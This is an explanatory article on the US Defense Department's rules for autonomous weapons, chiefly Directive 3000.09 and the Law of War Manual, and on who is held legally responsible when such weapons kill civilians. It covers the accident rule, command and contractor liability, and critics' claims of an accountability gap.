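# The US Department of Defense's position on who is responsible for the use of autonomous weapons

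## What do the Pentagon's rules require of people who use autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has had such weapons for decades and is working on more capable ones. It holds people responsible for their use. In mid-2026, a Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* restated this position, saying that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully.

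The Department sets out most of its position in two documents. Directive 3000.09 is the internal policy on how the armed forces design, test and use weapons with autonomous functions. The Law of War Manual is the Department's legal handbook for commanders and military lawyers. US diplomats have also defended the position in papers for UN talks in Geneva.

### The version in force

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). An amendment in 2017 changed only office titles and references. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first version on 25 January 2023 and is usually called by its number, DoDD 3000.09.

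That text was due for replacement in 2026. On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, and as of early December 2026 there is no public report of a new version. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still gave the January 2023 date on 13 August, with no later change, but that was three weeks before the deadline, so a later revision could have gone unnoticed. The wording below comes from the 2023 text, the latest publicly available, unless another year is given.

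### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive covers two classes of weapon, which differ in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under a definition the Department of Defense added in 2023, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile fired at a column of tanks that a gunner has selected is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone sent to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

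Semi-autonomous weapons may still automatically find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on how its crew intends to use it, and an inspector could not always determine it from the hardware.

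Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives the Phalanx as an example of an existing autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. Horowitz explains that a sailor normally controls the gun, but if more threats come in than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. The Navy has used the Phalanx in recent years against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Horowitz describes semi-autonomous weapons as "the precision-guided weapons of today". The AIM-120 air-to-air missile is semi-autonomous when a pilot launches it at an aircraft the pilot has selected.

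Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but asks only for an update to these definitions. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This matters for responsibility because the directive applies only to weapon systems. On its face, the directive does not cover software that merely proposes targets to a headquarters, however much the staff rely on the proposals. It also excludes cyber capabilities and mines.

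### The duty of care

Paragraph 1.2.b of the directive requires people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons to do so with "appropriate care". They must also follow the law of war, any treaties that apply, the safety rules for the weapon and the rules of engagement in force.

The glossary defines only the last of the three roles. An operator is a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The other two can be inferred from ordinary military practice. Aboard a ship with a Phalanx, for example, the captain authorizes its use, an officer directs its use by ordering the crew to switch to automatic mode, and the sailor at the console operates it. All three have the duty at the same time, and the clause does not rank them or divide the blame if something goes wrong. A later paragraph repeats the duty for combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge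 of US operations in a region or field of warfare.

The clause does not cover engineers, testers and contractors unless they also authorize, direct or operate the weapon. Other paragraphs cover their work and require the heads of the services to design systems that minimize failures and their consequences. The duty in the clause also applies to people who use other weapons, such as a pilot with a guided missile.

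Of the four bodies of rules, the law of war weighs most. Three of its duties come up again and again in the debate on autonomous weapons:

- **Distinction.** An attacker may direct attacks only at enemy fighters and other military targets, never at civilians as such.
- **Proportionality.** An attacker must hold back if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated.
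- **Precautions.** An attacker must take feasible steps to reduce the harm to civilians, for instance by checking the target or choosing another time.

Treaties can add limits on particular weapons. Safety rules are the Department's guidance on preventing serious mishaps. Rules of engagement are orders on when and against whom the military may use force, and commanders often make them stricter than the law requires.

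The text doesn't make clear what "appropriate care" adds to these rules. The Department of Defense defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state" in the glossary, but not "care". Because the clause joins care to the four bodies of rules with an "and", care should mean something more than obeying them. Suppose a crew skips a check that no rule required, and the gun then fires on a friendly aircraft. The text would allow an investigator to find a breach by asking what a competent crew would normally have done, or to find none by treating care as shorthand for the precautions that the law of war already requires.

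The rules require care, but they do not require people to prevent every error. The glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things that the commanders or operators had not meant to attack. Minimizing failures means reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Department adds that it does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, which a force could do by never firing. A strike on the wrong target therefore does not by itself prove that somebody lacked care.

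### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Users and care | "must do so with appropriate care" | "will do so with appropriate care" |
| Design of the weapon | "shall be designed" to allow human judgment | "will be designed" to allow human judgment |
| The person in charge of the weapon | "human operator" | "operator" |
| Purpose of testing and training | to "ensure" that systems function as anticipated | to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
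| Limits on an engagement | a timeframe that commander and operator intend | a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints |
| AI | no ethical principles | five ethical principles |

Appropriate care is probably still a duty, even though the first row shows "must" changing to "will". The Department of Defense already used "will" in 2012 for testing that nobody took to be optional, and in 2023 it also replaced "shall" with "will" in the design standard. This suggests a change of house style, although the next paragraph, on senior officials' approval of new weapons, still uses "must". The Department gave no sign of wanting to loosen the duty. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article the Department published the day the update came out, says that the core of the directive is unchanged and describes appropriate care as a requirement that the update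 maintains.

Dropping the word "human" changes even less, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person, so a computer cannot be one. Horowitz said the revision was meant to make the language clearer, in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the new directive did not radically alter the old one.

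In 2012 the rules required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as anticipated (fourth row). Since 2023 they have required only sufficient confidence that it will, which better reflects what testing can achieve. The rules therefore allow a commander to be given a weapon with some known chance of not working as anticipated, and the commander must account for that chance when deciding where to use it.

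The AI principles state plainly that people remain responsible, which the 2012 text did not. The Department adopted the five principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) in February 2020. The first requires personnel to apply suitable judgment and care, "while remaining responsible" for AI capabilities at every stage from development to use. This covers developers, whom the care clause leaves out. However, it applies only to AI capabilities, and it does not specify who in particular is responsible or set out any consequence. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a congressional watchdog's report of October 2026, in which officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the Department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition.

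### Human judgment as a design standard

Paragraph 1.2.b concerns the weapon's user, while 1.2.a concerns the weapon itself. Paragraph 1.2.a calls for designs that "allow" commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The word "allow" matters because a careless officer can still fail to exercise judgment with a well-designed weapon. A careful officer can also be unable to exercise it if the weapon's display doesn't show what the weapon is about to do. To prevent that, the directive prescribes controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

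The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In the US view, no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and setting, and the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it by hand.

The directive does not require a human "in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who must approve each engagement. Horowitz writes that the drafters deliberately left the phrase out. He says it suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons do not have. Human judgment means an informed decision by a person before the use of force. He illustrates this with a hypothetical air-to-air missile for a battle in which radio links have failed. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches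 the missile, which then turns on its seeker, finds a target by computer vision and destroys it. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz thinks this meets the standard of human judgment because accountable people decided to use force and to use this weapon.

His harder case is a future unmanned aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. The commander who authorized its use on the mission would be responsible for the force it used, even though no person chose which bomber to attack. An autonomous tank would be a still harder case because it could meet many different situations and targets. He expects it would need close human oversight and a narrow mission. The rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

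These examples show how long before firing people can exercise their judgment. They also seem to conflict slightly with the fifth AI principle, under which the Department will keep the ability "to disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behavior. It is not obvious that a missile nobody can recall meets this requirement. A built-in stop might be enough, since the directive lets a system end an engagement by itself when it cannot stay within its limits of time and place. Horowitz does not discuss this issue.

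Department officials do not always describe the standard correctly. The official quoted by NOTUS also said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This misdescribes the directive unless being "in the loop" only means having authorized or launched the weapon earlier. For nuclear weapons, however, Horowitz notes that a separate 2022 policy did promise a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on their use.

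### Why the law addresses the user and not the weapon

The legal reasoning for these requirements is in the Department's Law of War Manual. Section 6.5.9 of the 2015 edition states that the rules on conducting attacks, including distinction and proportionality, impose obligations on persons and not on weapons, because an object cannot have an obligation. A weapon's software may determine facts, such as whether a radar signal matches an incoming missile, but the person who uses the weapon must make the legal decision.

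A weapon therefore need not be able to judge distinction or proportionality itself. For example, a drone might recognize armored vehicles but be unable to notice civilians beside them. A commander with good reason to believe that a stretch of desert holds only enemy armor may be able to use the drone there lawfully. A commander who sent it over a crowded market town would be at fault. A weapon that could never be used lawfully should not reach a commander at all, because the directive requires lawyers to review each weapon beforehand.

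Under this argument, a person must do the whole of a task that the machine may be unable to do, and must do it early. Before activating the drone, the commander must estimate what it will meet, how far it will range and how reliably it distinguishes one vehicle from another. The 2023 directive's limits on time and area therefore matter to the law as well as to engineering, because an estimate that holds for ten minutes over one valley may be worthless for a day over a province. The directive also requires training on a system's limitations because a user who does not understand the weapon cannot make the estimate.

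### The legal weight of the two documents

The directive and the manual are Department documents, not statutes. The Department issued the directive on its own authority and can revise or cancel it without a vote in Congress. The directive applies only to the Department, and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic criticized the lack of a policy for the US government as a whole. When NOTUS reported on it in 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would have written some of the directive's testing rules into law and barred the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill did not specify what that judgment would involve either.

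The manual, by contrast, is guidance on what the Department takes the law to be, and it is expressly not intended to create rights that a person could enforce in court. The directive contains no penalty for a breach and no procedure for complaints. A family who lost relatives to an autonomous weapon could not sue on the ground that the operator had failed to take appropriate care under paragraph 1.2.b of the directive. The law of war would bind US forces in the same way even if the Department withdrew both documents.

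## Whom does the United States hold responsible, and when is it no one?

Directive 3000.09 sets a standard of conduct but does not specify who is responsible when a strike goes wrong. The United States has addressed that question mainly in papers for the Geneva expert group, where the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. In 2019 those states endorsed eleven Guiding Principles, which are non-binding statements on how existing law and good practice apply to such weapons. Under principle (b), people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Under principle (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, in part by keeping them within a responsible human chain of command.

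The core of the US theory is in a November 2017 working paper, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which has the same title as the directive and is on the website of the Department of Defense's general counsel. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) fills in the details.

### From the machine to its maker

Under the US position, the machine itself cannot be responsible, because it is neither a state nor a legal person. In 2020 the United States added that machines are not "intervening moral agents". In many legal systems, a second person's free and deliberate act can break the link between the first person's act and the harm. For example, someone who lends a friend a car is not usually responsible if the friend deliberately runs somebody over. On the US view, a weapon's selection of a target never breaks this link, so a captain who switches a gun to automatic cannot blame the gun.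 Whether the captain was at fault is a separate question.

The state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons. This is the firmest part of the theory because nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. However, state responsibility arises only from an internationally wrongful act, so if a strike broke no rule, the state isn't responsible either. The 2017 paper also lists the ways a state may hold its own people to account (investigations, criminal liability, civil liability and internal discipline) and lets the state choose among them.

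Individuals are responsible for their own decisions, according to their role and authority. For example, civilians must be warned before an attack where feasible, and the commander in charge of the attack decides whether a warning is feasible. A sailor at a console is therefore not responsible for the lack of a warning that only the commander could have ordered. But every combatant must show "due regard" for reducing the risk to civilians, according to the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). A sailor who sees a ferry on the display and says nothing could therefore be at fault, even if the captain is too.

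When duties are divided by role, one may go unperformed because each person thinks it belongs to someone else. Suppose headquarters and the ship's crew each assumed that the other would warn civilian traffic. The Law of War Manual places the duties on persons, so an investigator who followed its wording would look for an officer who had breached one. The 2017 paper places them on "States and other parties to a conflict" and has individuals carry them out. Under that wording, the state could have failed in its duty even if no single officer had. The United States probably did not intend the two documents to disagree, because in 2020 it named states, parties to a conflict and individuals together, as the Geneva group had done the year before. Still, the 2017 wording covers more cases in which many people each made a small mistake.

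The last group is the people who make and test the weapon. In 2017 the United States accepted that people who do wrong in development or testing could be held accountable, "at least" under domestic law. The 2020 commentaries list a designer, a developer and an official who authorizes acquisition alongside the commander and the operator. Each is responsible for "his or her decisions governed by IHL" (international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war).

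That wording covers little of what a private manufacturer does. It applies to individuals, not to the company itself, and only to decisions that the law of war governs. The United States stated in 2017 that this law does not, as such, require rigorous testing or sound development. An engineer who trains a target-recognition model on too few pictures of buses has done poor work, but has hardly made a decision under the law of war. An engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to hunt civilians much more clearly has. For most conduct between these two extremes, victims and prosecutors would have to rely on domestic law, where contractors have some immunity from lawsuits. The 2020 list is therefore more a statement of principle than a new source of liability.

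### Hindsight and accidents

Two rules narrow the responsibility of everybody on that list. Under the first, investigators must judge a decision only on the information available to the decision-maker at the time. They must also ask whether a commander acted in good faith on that information.

The other rule concerns accidents. The United States stated in the 2017 paper that mere accidents and equipment malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians. The reasoning is that the law forbids directing attacks at civilians, and nobody directs a malfunction. The United States worded the 2020 version slightly more carefully, stating that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not a violation "as such". Under both versions, someone may still be at fault for an earlier act or omission. If a gun misfires because its crew skipped a feasible check, the misfire is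 an accident, but skipping the check may still be a breach.

Whether the crew is responsible then depends on how much care it owed. The United States concedes that the law of war gives no simple answer, and refers to the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. Navies have had more than four decades to form such standards for the Phalanx gun, but there is little practice to consult for a drone that searches a city for targets. The few armed forces that first use such a drone will largely set the standard by which their own conduct is judged.

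The group in Geneva has endorsed only one of the two rules. It agreed in 2019 that people must make certain judgments in good faith on the information available to them at the time. The United States proposed the accident rule to the group in 2020. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), by the United States and five other countries (Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom), collects the group's agreed conclusions from 2017 to 2022 in an annex, and the accident rule is not among them. The rule may still be correct, but it is a US reading of the law.

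Under the accident rule, an accidental attack that kills civilians or friendly forces may not be a violation by anyone, but the Department still treats it as a failure to be prevented. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States gave such attacks as examples of the "unintended engagements" that the directive is meant to minimize.

### What a commander could be expected to know

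Testing and training affect how the rules on hindsight and accidents apply to a commander's decision, because they add to the "information available at the time". Testing shows what a weapon is likely to do, and training ensures that the commander has been told. A commander whose instructors explained that a sensor confuses buses with army trucks at dusk cannot later claim that such an error was unexpected.

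According to the 2020 commentaries, training, doctrine and procedures also give a state standards to which it can hold commanders and operators under its own law. US diplomats repeated this point in Geneva the same month, in the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), and added that users should refrain from unauthorized uses and modifications. A commander who departs from doctrine can therefore face discipline even if the strike did not violate the law of war.

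Under this arrangement, commanders have less to answer for if their force does little testing, because they know less about the weapon. The United States partly addressed this problem in 2019, when it wrote that relying on an autonomous function is reasonable "to the degree that" the function performs accurately and consistently. A commander with no test results therefore has no good basis for relying on the weapon. This standard works less well if testers supplied thin results and presented them with confidence. The fault then lies with the people who tested and approved the weapon, whose work the law of war barely regulates.

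### Targets the operator did not know of

How much a commander must know also depends on how the weapon is used. The 2019 paper describes three uses of autonomous functions, and the United States restated them in 2020 as draft conclusions for the group.

In the simplest case, an operator picks out an enemy air-defense system and fires a missile that recognizes its radar emissions and homes in on it. The legal analysis is almost the same as for an unguided weapon, because a person chose the target.

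A machine may instead inform a person's choice of target. For example, a radar can trace incoming rockets to their launch site so that artillery can fire back. The law of war governs the decision to rely on such tools even where the directive does not apply. The United States names three considerations: how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the operator gives its assessment against other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. It seems reasonable to rely on a machine in combat if it has very few false alarms and intelligence reports support its assessment. If false alarms are common, the decision is not urgent, and the context contradicts the machine's assessment, the operator should look for more information before striking.

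The hardest use to justify is against targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. The US examples are a system that shoots down incoming projectiles and a field of anti-tank mines laid across a mountain pass. In both, the commander expects a kind of target without knowing whether or when any particular one will arrive. The United States argues that such use can satisfy the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. For distinction, the commander must either intend to attack things that would be military targets, with a weapon reliable enough to direct force at them, or use the weapon against an area that is itself a military target. For proportionality, the commander weighs the civilian harm expected from activating the weapon. Precautions may include warning civilian air traffic, monitoring the weapon or using rounds that destroy themselves if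 they miss.

To estimate civilian harm, a commander should consider how many civilians will be in the area during the operation, how well the weapon recognizes targets, how much danger its strikes pose to bystanders, how many real targets are likely to be there, and how well the precautions work. The number of real targets matters because a weapon that encounters ten civilian trucks for every army truck has many more chances to make a mistake than one that encounters only army trucks. An error rate measured in one place may therefore be badly wrong in another. The 2019 paper warns of unanticipated problems if a force uses a weapon in ways its developers and testers did not contemplate, such as sending a missile built to hit one chosen target to find its own targets.

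These arguments are persuasive for the examples the United States chose, because very few civilian objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile. But the US papers give no number for "sufficient reliability", and that number would matter a great deal for a weapon that targets vehicles on roads.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a commander has drones that search an area for enemy trucks and attack them without further approval. A mission involves about 50 engagements. The drones misidentified 2 targets in 1,000 when the Department tested them in open country, but they misidentify 1 in 20 in a crowded town.

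| Setting | Error rate per engagement | Expected errors in 50 engagements | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, as tested | 0.002 | 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 | about 10% |
| Crowded town | 0.05 | 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 | about 92% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. The commander sends the drones into the town, and one destroys a bus full of civilians.

A commander who knew the drones' error rate for the town expected two or three wrong strikes and had to compare the likely deaths with the military advantage. For a routine patrol, the deaths would almost certainly be excessive. They might not be if the drones were the only way to stop an assault that would kill far more people. A weapon that is wrong once in 20 engagements is also probably not reliable enough to meet the requirement of distinction, although the United States has set no threshold. If the attack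 was unlawful, the commander is responsible for ordering it, and the United States is responsible as a state. An operator who also knew the error rate and launched the drones anyway may be responsible for that decision.

Suppose instead that the commander's training had covered the danger of using the drones in towns, and the commander ignored it. The rule against hindsight would offer little protection, because the information was available at the time. The commander could also be disciplined under military law for departing from training and procedure. Whether the commander violated the law of war is less certain, because the US papers require good faith and due regard but do not specify how careless a commander must be to breach those requirements.

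In another version, a tester falsified the results and reported the open-country rate for towns as well. A commander who relied on the report in good faith is not at fault, unless there were warning signs such as earlier mistakes in the same town. The tester is responsible, at least under domestic law. Whether the state is responsible is less clear. If the tester was a soldier, someone in the armed forces knew the true rate, so one could argue that the state knew it even though the commander did not. The US papers do not address whether what different people in the armed forces know can be combined and treated as the state's knowledge. If the tester worked for a private company, it would also be harder to attribute the fraud to the state.

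Finally, suppose that everyone did their job and the drone hit the bus because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Under the accident rule, this is not a violation. No individual is responsible, and neither is the state, because there was no wrongful act under the law of war. But anyone who sees the fault and can stop the other drones may have to do so as a feasible precaution, and a commander who launches them again the next day can no longer call the fault unforeseeable.

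A wrong strike for which no one is held responsible can also be a routine, expected result of using a weapon that works as tested. If the commander uses the drones only in open country, 100 missions will produce about 10 wrong strikes. The commander knows this in advance and may lawfully accept it on each mission, provided the expected harm is not excessive. The United States acknowledged in 2020 that "tragic outcomes" can occur even when all parties have complied with the law. The same is true of artillery, which also kills some civilians at a roughly predictable rate.

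### Changes since 2020

Later US papers keep this structure but change some of the wording. The joint draft articles of 2023 require reliance on autonomous functions to be consistent with "due diligence" as well as good faith. This makes it easier to hold responsible a commander who ignored training, because diligence is a more demanding test than good faith. The article on proportionality seems less strict. It forbids a commander to use the weapon when the commander "has assessed" that the civilian harm will be excessive. Read literally, it does not cover a commander who never made an assessment, so the duty of diligence has to cover that case.

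Another article bars developers from designing weapons to conduct engagements "that would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators". The ban cannot cover every weapon for which no one might be responsible, because any weapon can malfunction, and under the accident rule no one would then be responsible. The sponsors may have meant weapons that depart from the mission their commanders set, but the text does not define which engagements the ban covers. The final article states that the draft creates no new legal obligations.

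In its 2024 submission, the United States denied that new technology creates an accountability gap. It argued that autonomous weapons could improve accountability because their logs automatically record what they did. Logs would help an investigator tell a fault in the drone from a bad order, but they would not change who is liable. If the fault was unforeseeable, they would only confirm that no one is. The United States also restated individual responsibility in the submission, but left out its 2020 list of designers and developers. It did not withdraw the list, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, 2026) still describes the US position as covering those who design or approve the weapons.

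In 2025 the United States submitted another paper, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which, judging by its title, is more about the nature of the weapons than about liability. The United States also joined ten other states in a new version of the draft articles, up from five in March 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In a separate submission on military AI that year, it again started from the view that the law of war already provides the framework. Mako and Al-Thani found that US delegates held the same position at the March 2026 session, where they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

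The Geneva group's draft is close to the US theory on the main points. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because responsibility cannot pass to machines. Under the draft, states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, where the 2023 draft articles use "should". Its section on accountability does not include the accident rule. The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November the member states extended the talks for two years without committing to binding rules. A treaty is therefore unlikely to settle the status of the accident rule before 2028.

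## Do the critics show that an accountability gap remains?

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon released the first version of Directive 3000.09. In a press release carried by Common Dreams (2012), they warned that fully autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap", because it would be hard to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer legally responsible for a robot's actions. They said the law would then deter fewer violations and victims would see nobody punished.

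The two groups made their full argument in Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015). They were thinking more of future robots than of ship-defense guns like the Phalanx, although the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons covers both. In Budapest Business Journal's *Killer Robots and the Laws of Man*, Bonnie Docherty, who wrote the report, said it found that "in most cases no one would be held legally responsible". The groups did not claim that liability would always be impossible.

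### Criminal intent

Both sides agree that a machine cannot be guilty of a crime, because it has no intentions and punishing it would deter nothing. The same is true of a rifle, but critics argue that an autonomous weapon takes over a decision that a soldier used to make. A court can try a soldier who picks out a farmer and shoots, but if a robot does so, the prosecutor has to consider charging the operator who launched it or the commander who ordered the launch.

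A war crimes conviction generally requires that the accused intended the unlawful act or, on many readings of the law, knowingly took a serious risk of it. Carelessness is seldom enough. Docherty accepted that a commander who intentionally misused a robot to kill civilians might be guilty. The harder case is a commander who planned a lawful attack but whose weapon did something unforeseen.

Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, replied to *Losing Humanity* in 2013 that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling the particular engagement. Someone programmed the weapon and someone chose to use it, and either decision can be criminal. This argument covers more cases than the critics acknowledged. For example, a commander who knowingly sends unreliable drones into a town is not excused by not knowing which bus they would hit.

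The reply does not cover a commander who never asked about the error rate but should have. That commander was negligent, and international criminal law rarely punishes negligence. US military law can punish some negligence, for example as dereliction of duty, but that is a much less serious charge than a war crime.

If nobody could have foreseen a weapon's failure, nobody is guilty of it. Defenders of the US position point out that this is equally true when a fin jams on a guided bomb. The comparison is fair for broken parts, but it is less convincing when an autonomous weapon works as built and fails in conditions unlike any in its tests, because that failure comes from the weapon's normal operation. Such failures would probably be more common with a drone that roams a city than with a guided bomb.

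### Command responsibility

Command responsibility lets a court convict a commander who did not order a crime. The commander must have known, or should have known, that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and must have failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued that the doctrine does not fit robots, because a robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires and a commander cannot punish a robot.

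The usual reply is that the doctrine of command responsibility isn't needed here, because a commander who orders a launch is directly responsible for that decision. The doctrine still covers the actions of the commander's subordinates. Schmitt gives the example of a superior who should have known that a subordinate had programmed a weapon to commit war crimes, and did nothing.

The critics are right, though, that the doctrine of command responsibility does not cover a drone's mistakes, and this matters more than this reply suggests. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent or recklessness. If a platoon murders villagers on several patrols while its commander ignores the rumors, a court can convict the commander for failing to find out. If drones kill the same villagers by mistake, no subordinate has committed a crime, so the prosecutor must prove the commander's own guilty state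 of mind. That becomes easier once the first reports of deaths arrive, because a commander who has read them and launches again is knowingly taking a risk. Losing the doctrine would therefore matter most after a first incident, or where nobody passed the reports up.

### Suing the manufacturer

The critics also argued that victims would fail in civil court. In the United States the main obstacle is the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water.

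The Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that contractors would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government, and that juries would second-guess military design decisions.

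This defense may protect makers of autonomous weapons less than it protects helicopter makers. If the government specified only how accurate a target-recognition model had to be, and the contractor chose the training data, a court might find that the government never approved the feature that caused the deaths. A contractor who hid bad test results would fail the third condition.

A further obstacle is that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence suits against the US government, excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. Courts have used the same reasoning to protect contractors. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defense system. A federal appeals court rejected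 the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

So the critics are mostly right about civil suits over combat deaths. But neither obstacle is unique to autonomous weapons, and a family bombed because of a defective fuze would face both. Autonomy does make contractor immunity more important, because designers of autonomous weapons make more of the decisions that lead to a death.

### Which deaths fall into the gap

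| Cause of the civilian deaths | Who could be liable | Does the gap argument hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A commander used the weapon to kill civilians | The commander, for a war crime | No |
| A commander knowingly took a serious risk of unlawful harm | The commander, probably for a war crime | Mostly not |
| A commander should have known of the risk but did not | The commander, perhaps for a lesser offense | Partly |
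| Many people each made a small mistake | Possibly no individual, though the state may be responsible | Yes, for individuals |
| A contractor designed the weapon carelessly | Usually nobody in a US civil court | Yes, as with other weapons |
| The weapon had a fault that no reasonable test would have found | Nobody | Only if the deaths were unlawful |

The two sides disagree most about the last case. An accountability gap is unlawful harm for which no person can be held liable, so whether one exists depends largely on what makes harm unlawful. The critics tend to compare the robot with a soldier. A soldier who deliberately shot a bus full of civilians would have committed murder, so a robot that does the same seems to have committed a crime for which no one can be held liable. The United States looks only at what people decided, and under its accident rule there was no violation for anyone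 to be liable for. On that reading, there is no gap by definition, although the families' loss is the same.

Neither answer is fully satisfying. The critics' comparison would treat many ordinary misfires as crimes that no one committed. The US answer relies on a rule that the Geneva expert group has not endorsed. It also doesn't resolve cases of negligence or of many small mistakes, in which people were at fault but may not be punishable. The state's liability reduces the problem in those cases but doesn't provide the individual punishment the critics want.

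Human Rights Watch and the clinic have since added an argument that depends less on finding a guilty person. According to Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), their report of that year found that such weapons would violate several human rights, including the right to a remedy, which a victim holds regardless of the commander's state of mind. This argument is weak against the Pentagon's use of weapons abroad, because the United States has long held that its main human rights treaty does not bind it outside its own territory. The argument is stronger against police use at home, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover that use.

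The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, takes a position between the two sides. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that "the commander remains accountable", which is close to the US position. But the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warned that users will probably not know who or what their weapons will strike, or when and where.

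In a working paper for the Geneva group, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons themselves. It would ban those that target people directly and allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which are military however anyone uses them. A civilian truck carrying ammunition would be off limits. These restrictions would not make anyone liable for an unforeseeable fault, but they would keep the weapons away from many of the targets they are most likely to confuse with civilians.

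### The word "appropriate"

In their February 2023 review of the directive, Human Rights Watch and the clinic complained that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who decides. This matters in the cases of negligence, because an investigator needs a standard against which to show that a commander or a program office fell short.

Courts can apply an undefined term like "reasonable" care because thousands of decided cases show what it means. The directive's term "appropriate" has no such record. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and those reviews could have created one. But the groups cite a Department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the process. When the groups asked again in January 2023, an official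 declined to discuss individual weapons. Senior officials can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". More than ten years after the first directive, the public had no example of a weapon that the Pentagon had rejected for leaving too little room for human judgment.

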